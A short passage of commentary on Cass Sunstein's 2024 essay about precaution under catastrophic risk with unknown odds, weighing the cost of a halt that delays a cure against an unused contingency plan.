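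Sunstein criticizes maximin, but he ends his 2024 essay by accepting strong protective measures when a genuine catastrophe has unknown odds and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If we take too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". That is much harder to accept when the extra precaution is a halt that delays a cure for years than when it is a plan that nobody ever uses.
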